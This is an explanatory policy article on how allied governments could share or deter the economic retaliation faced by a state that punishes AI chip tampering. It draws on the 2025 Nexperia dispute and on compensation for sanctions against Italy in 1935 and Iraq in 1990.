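# Collective defence against economic coercion for states that punish AI chip tampering

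## Why a government that punishes chip tampering may need protection

In collective defence against economic coercion, several governments agree in advance to reduce, share or deter the economic harm that an outside state may do to one of them to make it change its policy. This could be useful in AI governance, where several proposals depend on states being willing to punish other states for breaking rules about AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models.

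No coalition of states has yet agreed on rules against AI chip tampering, but imagine that one has. Inspectors visiting a data centre find chips whose firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) has been altered to make them report a false location. The rules call for a penalty. The accused state denies the finding and announces that it will stop selling gallium, germanium and rare earths to any government that imposes the penalty. These are critical minerals, meaning that industry needs them and their supply is easy to disrupt. Every member of the coalition wants the penalty imposed, but each would prefer that another government impose it.

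### Governed chips, tampering and penalties

A governed chip is an AI chip bought or held under rules on its location or use, with safeguards or inspections to check compliance. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes several safeguards that engineers could build into the hardware. In a location check, servers in known places send the chip a signal, and the time its reply takes to arrive sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Under offline licensing, a chip needs a licence that its operations gradually use up, and it slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

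Treaty proposals also call for human inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in those facilities.

Tampering means altering a governed chip, its firmware or its seals to escape the rules. American law may soon cover it. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require exporters to report credible information that a chip has left its licensed location, gone to another user or undergone tampering, including efforts to disable or spoof. A June amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would let the Commerce Department decide whether to require such reports. The department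 might also require safeguards such as on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence act.

How well inspectors can detect tampering depends on who does it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects commercial firms to attack mostly through firmware and software, whereas a state's laboratories could open a chip and edit its circuits. Each chip must be altered individually, so even a capable state could hardly do this to thousands. Ansari therefore recommends a standard of tamper evidence, modelled on nuclear inspection, which accepts that a state may alter its chips but requires the alteration to leave traces that inspectors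 can find later.

Under that standard, someone still has to impose the penalty. With a tamper-proof chip, governments would not have to decide whether to punish tampering, because breaking the enclosure would destroy the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as tamper evidence with enforcement built in, and estimates that it is one to five years away. Ansari thinks hardware off-switches still need research and development, and doubts that many importing countries would let a foreign power disable their computers remotely.

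For now, the penalties are trade measures that a government adopts in its own name. It can ban chip sales to the offending state, exports of chipmaking machines to it, or servicing of machines already installed there. Ansari rates chip export controls as usable today. For machines and servicing, the nearest model is the MATCH Act, an American bill that concerns China's chip industry in general, not tampering. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would ban exports to China of deep-ultraviolet lithography systems, which print circuits on silicon. Faisal adds that negotiators have softened the rules on servicing, so that a company would need American permission to maintain restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban.

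### What counts as economic coercion

Economic coercion is the use or threat of trade, investment or supply restrictions to change another government's policy. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), it occurs when a country outside the Union uses or threatens a measure that affects trade or investment to make the Union or one of its members adopt, change or drop a particular act, and so interferes with a decision that is legitimately theirs to make.

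Under the definition, a threat is enough to count as coercion. The pressure can target a government merely for stating a position, so the definition would protect one that had only endorsed the inspectors' findings. The coercive measure can also be an omission, which could include an export office leaving licence applications for minerals unanswered.

However, the coalition's own penalty is also coercion on the plain definition, since it restricts trade to change how another state treats its chips. Many governments consider sanctions in general to be coercive. In June 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to create a yearly day of protest against "unilateral coercive measures", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*. Sponsors of the draft, the United Nations' *International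 Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* (2025), included China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A United Nations transcript shows that Eritrea, speaking for the draft's main sponsors, called "sanctions" a misleading word for political and economic compulsion. That November an Assembly committee adopted a text against economic coercion of developing countries by 123 votes to 15, with 39 abstentions, according to the United Nations record.

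Such votes are not binding, and several of the June sponsors are under Western sanctions. The votes still suggest that a state accused of tampering would find sympathy if it claimed to be the victim.

The EU regulation partly helps to distinguish the coalition's penalty from the retaliation against it. The Union's institutions must consider, when deciding whether a measure is coercion, whether the country behind it has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether that country first made serious, good-faith attempts to settle the matter. A penalty that follows an inspection, under rules the accused state has signed, would do well on both criteria, while a penalty against a state that never joined the agreement would do worse. But the retaliating state can use the same criteria, for instance by presenting its mineral ban as a control on goods with military uses, so the labels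 "penalty" and "retaliation" reflect only which measure came first.

### Three kinds of retaliation

A punished state may retaliate by closing its market to the enforcing state's exports. Exporters then lose sales, though they can recover some of the loss by finding other buyers, usually at a lower price. Allies can make matters worse if their companies replace the blocked exports with their own, which is called backfilling. The retaliating state then still gets its goods and loses very little by closing its market to the enforcing state.

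The coercing state may instead withhold inputs, as in the mineral threat above, or as China did with Nexperia chips during its 2025 dispute with the Netherlands. The damage can exceed the value of the missing input, because a factory that lacks one cheap material may have to stop a whole production line. The damage is also delayed, since production can continue until stocks run out.

Finally, the retaliating state may act against particular firms by investigating their local subsidiaries, fining them or refusing them licences. It can also apply such pressure outside its own territory. The preamble to the European Union regulation also covers harm that a foreign government does through entities it controls inside the Union. Stockpiles do not help a company that has lost its licence to operate, and the company may need years to find another market.

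Allies can discourage economic coercion through deterrence by denial, which makes an act achieve little, or deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation. A stockpile of gallium is an example of denial, because if the supplier stops its shipments, the factories keep running and the government has less reason to give way. A promise by ten governments to raise tariffs together if anyone coerces one of them is an example of punishment.

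Denial has the advantage of not depending on anyone's resolve, because the stockpile is there even if the allies quarrel. But somebody has to pay for it beforehand and guess correctly which goods will be withheld. Threatening punishment costs little, but it works only if the retaliating state believes that governments it has not targeted would accept losses to defend one that it has.

RAND's *The Global Movement Against China's Economic Coercion Is Accelerating* (2023), a commentary by two researchers at the American policy institute, recommends both coordinated trade or travel bans against the coercer and aid to the target, either as money or as help selling the goods the coercer has shut out. It also suggests joint denunciations, which it describes as the least burdensome option. The other measures may expose the helpers to retaliation, restrict their businesses' trade or require public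 spending.

### Many beneficiaries, one target

If a penalty discourages tampering, every member of a chip governance coalition gains, including those that did nothing. The harm from retaliation may be shared much less evenly, because the punished state chooses whom to retaliate against. It can pick a small country, as China did when it targeted Lithuania in 2021. Lithuania's economy was less than a two-hundredth the size of China's, according to RAND's figures.

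The punished state can also single out the member whose participation the penalty depends on. According to Ansari, three companies, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, dominated the production of advanced logic chips in 2023, and the controls on chipmaking machines depend heavily on one Dutch firm, ASML. This concentration makes the penalties strong, but it also means that the punished state needs to frighten only two or three governments.

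Exposure to China varies even among large economies. RAND calculates that China accounted for 15 percent of America's goods trade in 2021 and 16 percent of the EU's, but 23 percent of Japan's and 24 percent of South Korea's. Shares of total trade are a rough measure, since they do not measure whether a country could replace what it buys. Still, they suggest that some members of a coalition that included Asian countries would have much more to lose than others.

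RAND warns of a chilling effect, in which smaller states avoid policies that China might dislike before China has done anything. This would be hard to detect in a chip governance coalition, because a frightened government could say that the evidence of tampering was inconclusive, ask for a second inspection or wait for a partner to move first. If every member waits, the accused state escapes the penalty without withholding any shipments.

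### The participation condition

A short inequality shows when a government would take part in spite of the risk. Suppose that it can either join in the penalty or stay out. If it joins, it obtains a gain B, pays a cost K for imposing the penalty, and faces a probability p that the punished state retaliates. Retaliation would cause a loss L if the country had no protection. Stocks and other suppliers avert a share s of this loss, leaving (1 − s)L, and partners repay a share c of what is left. The expected loss from retaliation is therefore p(1 − s)(1 − c)L. If the government stays out, it avoids K and the retaliation, but its partners impose a cost D on it. Joining is at least as good as staying out when

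B − K − p(1 − s)(1 − c)L ≥ −D,

or, with the terms rearranged,

**B + D ≥ K + p(1 − s)(1 − c)L.**

| Symbol | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| B | The state's gain from taking part | How much its participation adds to the penalty's effect |
| D | The cost that partners impose if it stays out | Pressure from allies |
| K | Its own cost of imposing the penalty | Which goods and services it must stop selling |
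| p | The chance of retaliation, from 0 to 1 | Joint counter-threats lower it |
| L | The loss from retaliation without any protection | Dependence on the punished state |
| s | The share of L that stocks or other suppliers avert | Stockpiles and new suppliers raise it |
| c | The share of the remaining loss that partners repay | Compensation schemes raise it |

B includes only the benefit the state would lose by staying out, so it is smaller than it may look. If the others will punish the tampering anyway, a state that stays out still gets most of the added security, and its B is close to zero. B is larger for a state whose machines or chips are essential to the penalty, because no effective penalty would be possible without it.

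The argument over the MATCH Act gives an idea of K. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reported in October that a ban on selling and servicing chip machines in China would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The loss may be lower under the softer servicing rules. The figure also measures one company's revenue, not the cost to the Dutch economy.

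The bill also illustrates D. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, the bill would give allied countries 150 days to adopt comparable controls, and if they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. A country that stayed out would then lose many of the same sales, so D would be close to K. When the two are equal, they cancel, leaving only B and the expected loss from retaliation.

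Pressure of this kind provokes political opposition. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch objections, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The wording of the EU's definition of coercion could cover an ally that restricts trade to make a member state adopt export controls. A coalition that relied on a high D would be coercing its own members to prepare them to resist outside pressure.

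The remaining terms, p, s and c, are the ones that collective defence is meant to change, and they interact. Compensation covers only what stocks have failed to avert, so a larger stock leaves less for a fund to do. If retaliation is possible and some loss remains after stocks, the smallest share that partners must repay is

c = 1 − (B + D − K) / [p(1 − s)L].

A result below zero means that the state would join without compensation.

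Stocks and compensation may also lower p through deterrence by denial, because a government with little to gain from a mineral ban has less reason to impose one. A joint counter-threat targets p directly, but if it fails, the coercing government may widen its measures and increase L.

The inequality simplifies the decision by treating a government as one decision-maker weighing averages. A minister may fear the closure of one town's main factory more than a larger loss spread over the whole country. The inequality also assumes that partners will keep their promises. The government's decision will be influenced by the share c that it expects to receive, and a fund that needs a new vote in every partner's parliament may do little to raise that expectation.

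Protection against retaliation would not reduce K, even if stocks and compensation covered the entire loss. If K is greater than B + D for a state, it will not join in the penalty unless its partners help to pay for the enforcement itself.

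## The Netherlands and Nexperia: retaliation met without allied help

In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a company that makes cheap, simple chips. China responded four days later with an export measure that soon threatened car production across Europe. Partners expressed support for the Dutch, but it was the United States and China that announced chip shipments would resume. Although the case involved neither AI chips nor tampering, it is a recent example of a government that angered China and then had to deal with the retaliation largely alone.

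Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and grew out of the Dutch electronics group Philips. Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, gave parliament a timeline of the affair in *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (2025). It begins in 2017, when Chinese investors bought the company. Wingtech, a Chinese technology group, acquired a majority stake in December 2019.

### From the American listing to the Dutch reversal

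On 2 December 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department announced that it had put Wingtech on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply it. The department cited a risk that technology would reach China's military, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). Nexperia (2025), Wingtech's Dutch subsidiary, pointed out that the licence requirements did not apply to it at that time.

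The Affiliates Rule changed this by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by a listed one. The Commerce Department released the rule on 29 September 2025, with a 60-day grace period, as Evertiq reported in *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention* (2025).

On 30 September Karremans issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block company decisions that might harm production capacity, knowledge or continuity. In his letter to parliament of 14 October, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he limited the order to one year and stressed that normal production could continue. Karremans said he had acted because Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to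 a foreign company he owned.

The next day several directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to investigate the company. The court provisionally suspended Zhang on 2 October. After a hearing, it confirmed the suspension on 7 October and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

Between the two court decisions, at a meeting on 4 October, Chinese officials told the Dutch that an export control on Nexperia would take effect that day. China required a licence for every Nexperia product but did not ban exports, as Karremans explained in written answers to parliament, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025). Dutch News, in *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025), mistakenly called the control a full export ban. Because licensing was slow and uncertain, customers ran short of chips and some stopped production,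 according to the ministry's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 19 November. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen had warned of imminent factory closures, as Tan (2026) recounts in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*.

Days later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year trade truce. According to Tan, the truce lowered tariffs, delayed the Affiliates Rule by a year and paused China's controls on rare earths. A White House factsheet of 1 November showed that the talks had also covered Nexperia's chips.

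Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called this "a constructive step" and welcomed China's measures to restore supply as a show of goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. A month later, in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (2025), he wrote that the cabinet was keeping the order in reserve. Tan places the reversal in January 2026 and attributes Zhang's suspension to the government, but the Dutch documents contradict both claims.

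China therefore got only part of what its side wanted. Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025) reported on 30 October that Wingtech wanted Zhang back as part of any deal. Karremans could not have offered this, because the court had ordered Zhang's suspension. A chip governance coalition might likewise find it easier to keep a penalty in place if an independent body imposed it.

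### Why cheap chips gave China leverage

Carmakers cannot finish a car without Nexperia's chips, which control parts such as airbags and lighting. Nexperia makes its wafers, the discs that hold many chips, mainly in Germany and the United Kingdom. It then ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where the chips are cut out, packaged and tested. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, the head of Nexperia's Chinese arm told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). China could thus hold back most of a European company's output by controlling the last and simplest stage of production.

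Carmakers could not switch to any other transistor because, as Tan explains, uncertified alternatives do not meet the reliability standards for cars. It is hard to tell from this case how long it takes to qualify a substitute. European carmakers took until January 2026, three months after the Chinese measure, to find a way around the shortage, and some shipments from China had resumed by then. Replacing Nexperia completely could have taken longer.

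Few companies had the stocks to wait that long, Karremans said in a debate on 4 December, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*. The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines continued to deliver as usual, but if the Dongguan figure is right, they and any other sites had been handling only about 30 percent of shipments. The share of losses averted by stocks and other suppliers, s in the participation condition, was low.

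The size of the loss, L, is unknown. When two members of parliament asked for an overview of the economic damage, Karremans answered that it would be large if China refused or delayed licences and warned that production lines could stop, but he gave no estimate of lost output. Much of the damage fell outside the Netherlands, on carmakers in countries that had taken no part in the decision. A scheme that compensated only the enforcing state would not have covered these losses, and the affected companies could have pressed their own governments to make the Dutch back down.

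### What allies did

The Dutch government consulted no partner before issuing the order. It informed Germany and the United Kingdom on 30 September, because Nexperia has factories there. It told the United States and China almost immediately afterwards, and the European Commission soon after that. Karremans argued that informing more people would have made a leak more likely, and that a leak could have caused the transfers he wanted to prevent.

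Members of parliament disagreed about this in December. Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt thought the intervention understandable but said the minister could have telephoned his European colleagues, which would have strengthened his position towards China. Martens-America of the liberal VVD compared this to asking the neighbourhood chat group for permission while one's house was on fire. Dassen replied that the decision had set all of European industry on fire.

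After China acted, Dutch officials were in almost daily contact with other governments. European partners repeatedly expressed understanding, and the Commission supported the Dutch talks with Beijing. This diplomatic backing was useful, but Karremans's timeline records no joint counter-measure or compensation, and no role for the G7's platform on economic coercion. Tan also concludes that Dutch industry faced the retaliation without a coordinated response.

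The Dutch negotiated with China directly. Karremans spoke to China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, on 21 October, and senior officials went to Beijing in November. But the turning point came in talks between the United States and China. On 19 November the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs was still verifying reports about how companies could apply for exemptions under the arrangement the two countries had announced.

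### The dispute over motive

Karremans has denied acting for Washington. He told parliament that American officials had played no role in the order, and that earlier talks with them were mainly about Dutch fears that the Affiliates Rule would harm Nexperia.

Court papers make it harder to separate the two matters. *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (Dutch News, 2025) quotes the minutes of a meeting on 12 June 2025, at which American officials told the Dutch it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". A longer quotation in an AFP report carried by Energy Daily (2025) shows that this was the condition for an exemption from the Entity List. The Dutch government has confirmed that it sought an exemption from the Affiliates Rule for Nexperia. In terms of the participation condition, the Netherlands faced a D, a penalty that an ally would impose if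 nothing changed at the company.

There was also a good deal of evidence against Zhang. According to the court papers, he dismissed several managers and ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, although it needed only about a third of that amount. Karremans decided in principle on 25 September, before the Affiliates Rule appeared, but his ministry had warned Nexperia in June about the coming restrictions, so the timing does not rule out American influence.

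In its decision of 11 February 2026, summarised in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found indications that Zhang changed the company's strategy under the threat of coming sanctions and stopped honouring agreements with the ministry. If so, the American rule helped to cause the conduct that the Dutch government then tried to stop, which would link the rule to the Dutch intervention even without any American instruction. The court added that the minister's order played no part in its own decision.

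Whatever the motive, the order came one day after the American rule. Grinwis, a member of parliament for the ChristenUnie, remarked that the Chinese authorities might see the two as connected. Karremans had tried to prevent this by telling Beijing at once that the order was not directed against China. Beijing retaliated anyway, and the *People's Daily* called the intervention "robbery in legal disguise".

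### A divided company in 2026

Exports restarted, but the company remained split. In December 2025 Karremans said that China had not lifted its measure, although many companies reported receiving licences. By then Nexperia's Chinese arm had begun to operate separately, and the Dutch head office had lost control of the finishing work there.

Each half of the company has since tried to replace what the other supplied. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The Chinese arm, which lost its European wafers, says it needed less than 11 months to begin mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers, according to the state newspaper *China Daily*'s *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026).

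Wingtech and Nexperia are also fighting in court. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others (Zhang, 2026). Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026), a claim Wingtech rejects (Global Times, 2026). On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors, with fines that Wingtech puts at up to €300 million in total. Wingtech intends to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

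The American pressure may also return, because the Commerce Department has extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule only until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

### What chip controls had already cost the Dutch and Japanese

The Netherlands and Japan had made sacrifices for American chip policy before. In 2023, under American pressure, both aligned their export controls with those of the United States. This mainly affected ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker.

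ASML and Tokyo Electron lost sales of restricted models under the controls, but their sales of other equipment to China boomed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported in July 2024 that China had provided nearly half of ASML's second-quarter revenue of $5.2 billion, compared with 15 to 20 percent in earlier years. For Tokyo Electron the share was over 40 percent of almost $12 billion in annual sales. Chinese buyers had stockpiled equipment before the controls began, and both companies could still sell them older machines. A wider ban would have put this Chinese revenue at risk, around $2.6 billion a quarter for ASML and at least $4.8 billion a year for Tokyo Electron.

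American chip companies complained that ASML and Tokyo Electron were filling the gaps they had left in China. This resembles backfilling, except that Washington's own controls had closed the market to the American companies. The U.S. government reportedly threatened to block sales of foreign machines containing even tiny amounts of American technology. ASML's shares fell 11 percent and Tokyo Electron's fell 7.5 percent on the news, though they recovered when an exemption seemed likely. Unnamed Japanese officials said they would not comply.

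Tan argues that Washington later devalued these sacrifices by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chip to China. Making an H200 requires ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so Nvidia can now sell China a chip made with machines that the Netherlands had agreed not to let China have. The ban on the machines still has an effect, because buying chips does not teach China how to make them. But if the Dutch also accepted the loss to limit China's computing power, every H200 sold there works against that aim. A government that expects its partners to resume their own sales later has less reason to bear the cost K of a penalty now.

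### Would a joint threat have worked?

Tan suggests that the allies could instead have warned Beijing that if it stopped exports of finished Nexperia chips, they would all restrict goods that China could not easily replace, such as computer-controlled machine tools, chemical precursors and aircraft components. The United States and the European Union each take 15 to 16 percent of China's exports, so together they have considerable leverage. Tan accepts that the threat would be credible only if every member kept to it.

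In October 2025 the allies hardly had time to make such a threat, because they had not known the Dutch order was coming and China acted four days after it. Only a standing commitment could have been ready in time, and its members would still have had to decide whether it covered this case. Tan treats the order as a move to comply with American rules. Karremans denies this, but he also said national security prevented him from publishing his evidence. Allies would have had to risk their own trade for an intervention whose grounds most of them could not examine.

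China's use of a licence requirement instead of an export ban would have caused another difficulty, because Beijing could have said for weeks that it was processing applications while carmakers were running out of chips. Restricting machine tool exports in response might have hurt China later than the shortage hurt Europe, since Chinese factories could have kept using the tools they already had. Restrictions on chemicals or aircraft parts might have worked faster.

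The wafers are a small test of how long such pressure lasts. Karremans had hoped that China's need for European wafers and Europe's need for Chinese finishing would restrain both sides. When Dassen asked how soon China could make the wafers itself, he declined to answer in public. If the Chinese arm's account is accurate, mass production began in less than a year. That does not prove that the new wafers match the old ones in volume or quality, but it suggests that some supposedly irreplaceable goods can be replaced quite soon.

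In Tan's favour, the chips did start moving after a larger power took up the matter, and the White House factsheet came only 28 days after the Chinese measure. But Washington obtained this in a bargain that included delaying its own Affiliates Rule, so the outcome is weak evidence that threats work. The United States also wanted rare earths from China, and might have hesitated to risk them for Dutch chips. A joint threat made in advance might have made Beijing hesitate, but one improvised that October would probably have come too late.

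### How far the case resembles punishing tampering

A government that punished chip tampering could face a similar sequence. The Dutch acted against specific misconduct, and China retaliated by targeting a narrow input that was hard to replace. The retaliation came faster than allies could organise a response, and the damage spread to countries that had not been consulted.

But the Dutch order was meant to keep a company's production in Europe, not to penalise China, and it enforced a national law that China had never agreed to. A coalition could have inspectors' findings to show its members and rules that set the penalty in advance. It would also need less secrecy, since a state whose chips had been inspected would already know it was under suspicion. Consulting allies beforehand should therefore be easier than it was for Karremans.

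China had unusually direct leverage over Nexperia because the company finished most of its chips there. A state accused of tampering might have no comparable leverage over the enforcing state, or might have more through its mineral supplies. The Dutch government also had a strong reason to risk retaliation, because it believed Europe would otherwise lose Nexperia's factories and knowledge. A government that punishes tampering could well gain less (a smaller B) and would then need more protection against the same retaliation.

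## Paying states for the cost of sanctions: Italy in 1935 and Iraq in 1990

A state that enforces sanctions loses trade even if the target never retaliates. This loss is K in the participation condition. Governments tried to repay one another for such losses after they imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935 and on Iraq in 1990. Britain gave Yugoslavia slightly easier access to its market for eggs, poultry and bacon in return for taking part in the sanctions on Italy. After the embargo on Iraq began, the United States persuaded donors to pledge about $16 billion to affected countries.

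### The League's promise of mutual support

Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War to keep the peace. Under Article 16 of its treaty, the Covenant, members had to cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of its obligations. In Article 16(3), members promised to support one another in these economic and financial measures, so as to minimise the resulting loss and inconvenience. They also promised to help one another resist any special measures that the offending state aimed at one of them. The Covenant therefore covered both the cost of enforcement, K, and the loss from retaliation, L.

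Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations, on 3 October 1935. Between 11 and 19 October, a Co-ordination Committee of League members adopted five proposals, which the Irish Statute Book's *Proposals Adopted by the Co-ordination Committee* reproduces in full. Governments were to stop selling arms to Italy, lending to it and importing its goods. They were also to stop selling it transport animals, rubber and some metals and ores, but not oil or coal.

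In Proposal V, on mutual support, governments agreed to replace Italian imports, as far as their needs allowed, with similar goods from other participating states. They would also be willing to negotiate about buying more from any participant that had lost sales in Italy.

The rest of Proposal V dealt with the most-favoured-nation clauses in many trade treaties. Under such a clause, a country that lowers a tariff for another country must lower it for its treaty partner too. If Britain cut its duty on Yugoslav eggs, other egg exporters with such treaties could demand the same cut, and Yugoslavia would gain little. States that had not lost any sales of a product therefore agreed not to claim the privileges that others received for it. Some participants also benefited from low tariffs only because another participant had granted them to Italy, and governments promised to keep those tariffs low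 despite the sanctions.

Proposal V provided no money and set no amounts, deadlines or method of measuring losses. A government could comply with its main clause just by agreeing to talk. The proposal also contained nothing on special measures against a single member, although Article 16(3) had promised support against these too.

### What Yugoslavia lost and what Britain gave

Yugoslavia sold mainly timber and farm products to Italy. A British trade minister, Captain Wallace, told the House of Commons in February 1936 that Yugoslavia would probably lose over one-fifth of its total exports because of sanctions, according to British Official Wireless' *Concessions from Sanctions*. Hansard, the record of the British parliament, shows that Yugoslav exports to Italy fell from 171 million dinars in the first quarter of 1935 to 17.5 million in the same quarter of 1936. At the exchange rates given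 there, that is a fall from about £800,000 to £80,000.

Britain negotiated its concessions with a Yugoslav official who visited London in November 1935. British Official Wireless' *Trade Agreement* reported that Britain justified them by citing Article 16(3) and the particular hardship Yugoslavia had suffered. An order of 20 December lowered the tariffs on eggs, dead turkeys and dead fowls, and Britain also let in more bacon.

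Walter Runciman, the president of the Board of Trade, said he could not put an exact value on the concessions, but reported that from January to April 1936 British imports of Yugoslav eggs and bacon were a little over £30,000 higher than a year earlier, while imports of poultry were about £33,000 lower. Yugoslavia's sales of the favoured goods to Britain had therefore fallen slightly overall. Even if the concessions produced the whole £30,000 increase and the fall in poultry is ignored, the gain was about 4 percent of what Yugoslavia had lost in Italy over a shorter period.

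The comparison is somewhat unfair to Britain. Poultry sales might have fallen further without the lower tariff, and Yugoslavia could sell some of its timber and food elsewhere, perhaps to other governments acting on Proposal V. Still, Britain, one of the world's largest importers, granted special concessions only to Yugoslavia, as Runciman confirmed in April (Hansard 1936).

Britain's own exports to Italy, including re-exports, fell by about £2.6 million in the same quarter, more than three times the Yugoslav figure, though Britain's economy was far larger. In June 1936 a member of parliament asked why the government was compensating Yugoslavia while refusing to compensate British subjects. Runciman replied that the government could not pay for losses caused by the sanctions, according to Hansard. Tariff concessions avoided part of this difficulty because they required no payment from the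 budget. They cost the Treasury only customs revenue, but they also hurt British farmers who competed with the imports.

Only part of Yugoslavia's loss came from its own embargo, which still allowed most kinds of exports, including timber and food. Yugoslav sales to Italy fell by 90 percent anyway, partly because the sanctions left Italy less able to pay. League members had stopped buying Italian goods, so Italy earned less foreign currency, and they had stopped lending, so it could not easily buy on credit. A CIA review of *The Economic Weapon*, Nicholas Mulder's history of sanctions, describes this as the "Treasury way" of applying pressure, which aimed to run down the target's financial reserves, so the fall in Italy's buying power was intended.

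Italy could also have cut its purchases from sanctioning states to punish them. The trade figures do not show whether Italy bought less because it had run out of money or because it was retaliating, and a Yugoslav timber merchant would have lost the sale either way. This is a good argument for covering both kinds of loss, as the Covenant did on paper.

The British concessions were to last only as long as the sanctions. Runciman said on 30 June 1936 that the order would end if sanctions did (Hansard), and they ended on 15 July, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*. Yugoslavia did not conclude a trade agreement with Italy until 26 September (*Milan Stojadinović and Italian-Yugoslav relations (1935-1941)*). Its exporters may therefore have spent about ten weeks with neither the concessions nor settled terms for selling to Italy, their old market.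 A coalition that compensates its members only while a penalty lasts would leave them with the same gap, since customers who have found other suppliers may not return at once.

Two days before the sanctions ended, Viscount Cranborne told the Commons that Britain had adequately met its obligations under Proposal V. Another member asked whether Yugoslavia's recent treaty with Germany suggested that it was dissatisfied with the compensation, but Cranborne would not draw that conclusion (Hansard). Germany, which had left the League, was by then taking over markets in south-eastern Europe that Italy had built up (Tiedtke 2015). In March 1937 Yugoslavia also signed a political treaty with Italy, which Hepburn, in *Britain and the Question of Yugoslav Neutrality 1930–1937*, considers important for the European balance of power. Yugoslavia had other reasons to come to terms with both countries, including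 the League's failure to stop Italy in Ethiopia. British purchases of eggs and bacon were far too small to give it much of an alternative.

### A right to consult

The United Nations Charter of 1945 contains a weaker promise. Article 49 requires members to help each other carry out measures that the Security Council has decided on. Under Article 50, any state, including a non-member, that faces "special economic problems" from carrying out those measures has a right to consult the Council about a solution. But the Council does not have to find a solution, and nobody has to pay for one. In an opinion quoted in a United Nations survey of the Charter, the International Court of Justice later cited Article 50 as a sign that the full financial effect of enforcement on members is hard to foresee.

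After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s, Portugal, which then ruled Mozambique, asked to discuss the compensation it thought Mozambique was owed. The Council took no action. It did more for Zambia, sending a mission there in 1973 to work out what the country needed to reroute its trade. Donors covered that year's capital costs in full, although UN bodies later complained that the aid was insufficient. This history comes from *Economic Assistance to States Affected by the Implementation of the Security Council* (1993), a report by UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali.

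The sanctions on Iraq were a much larger test. The Security Council imposed its embargo on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and 21 states asked for consultations under Article 50. They ranged from neighbouring Jordan to Uruguay and the Seychelles, and together they estimated their losses at more than $30 billion. Those estimates may be high, since a state hoping for aid has a reason to estimate generously.

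A committee of the Council examined the requests one by one. For each country it recognised an urgent need, appealed to all states for help and invited international agencies to review their aid programmes. The committee had no fund to draw on. In March 1991 the 21 states wrote jointly that the appeals had "not evoked responses commensurate with the urgent needs of the affected countries". The Council responded in April with what it called a solemn appeal.

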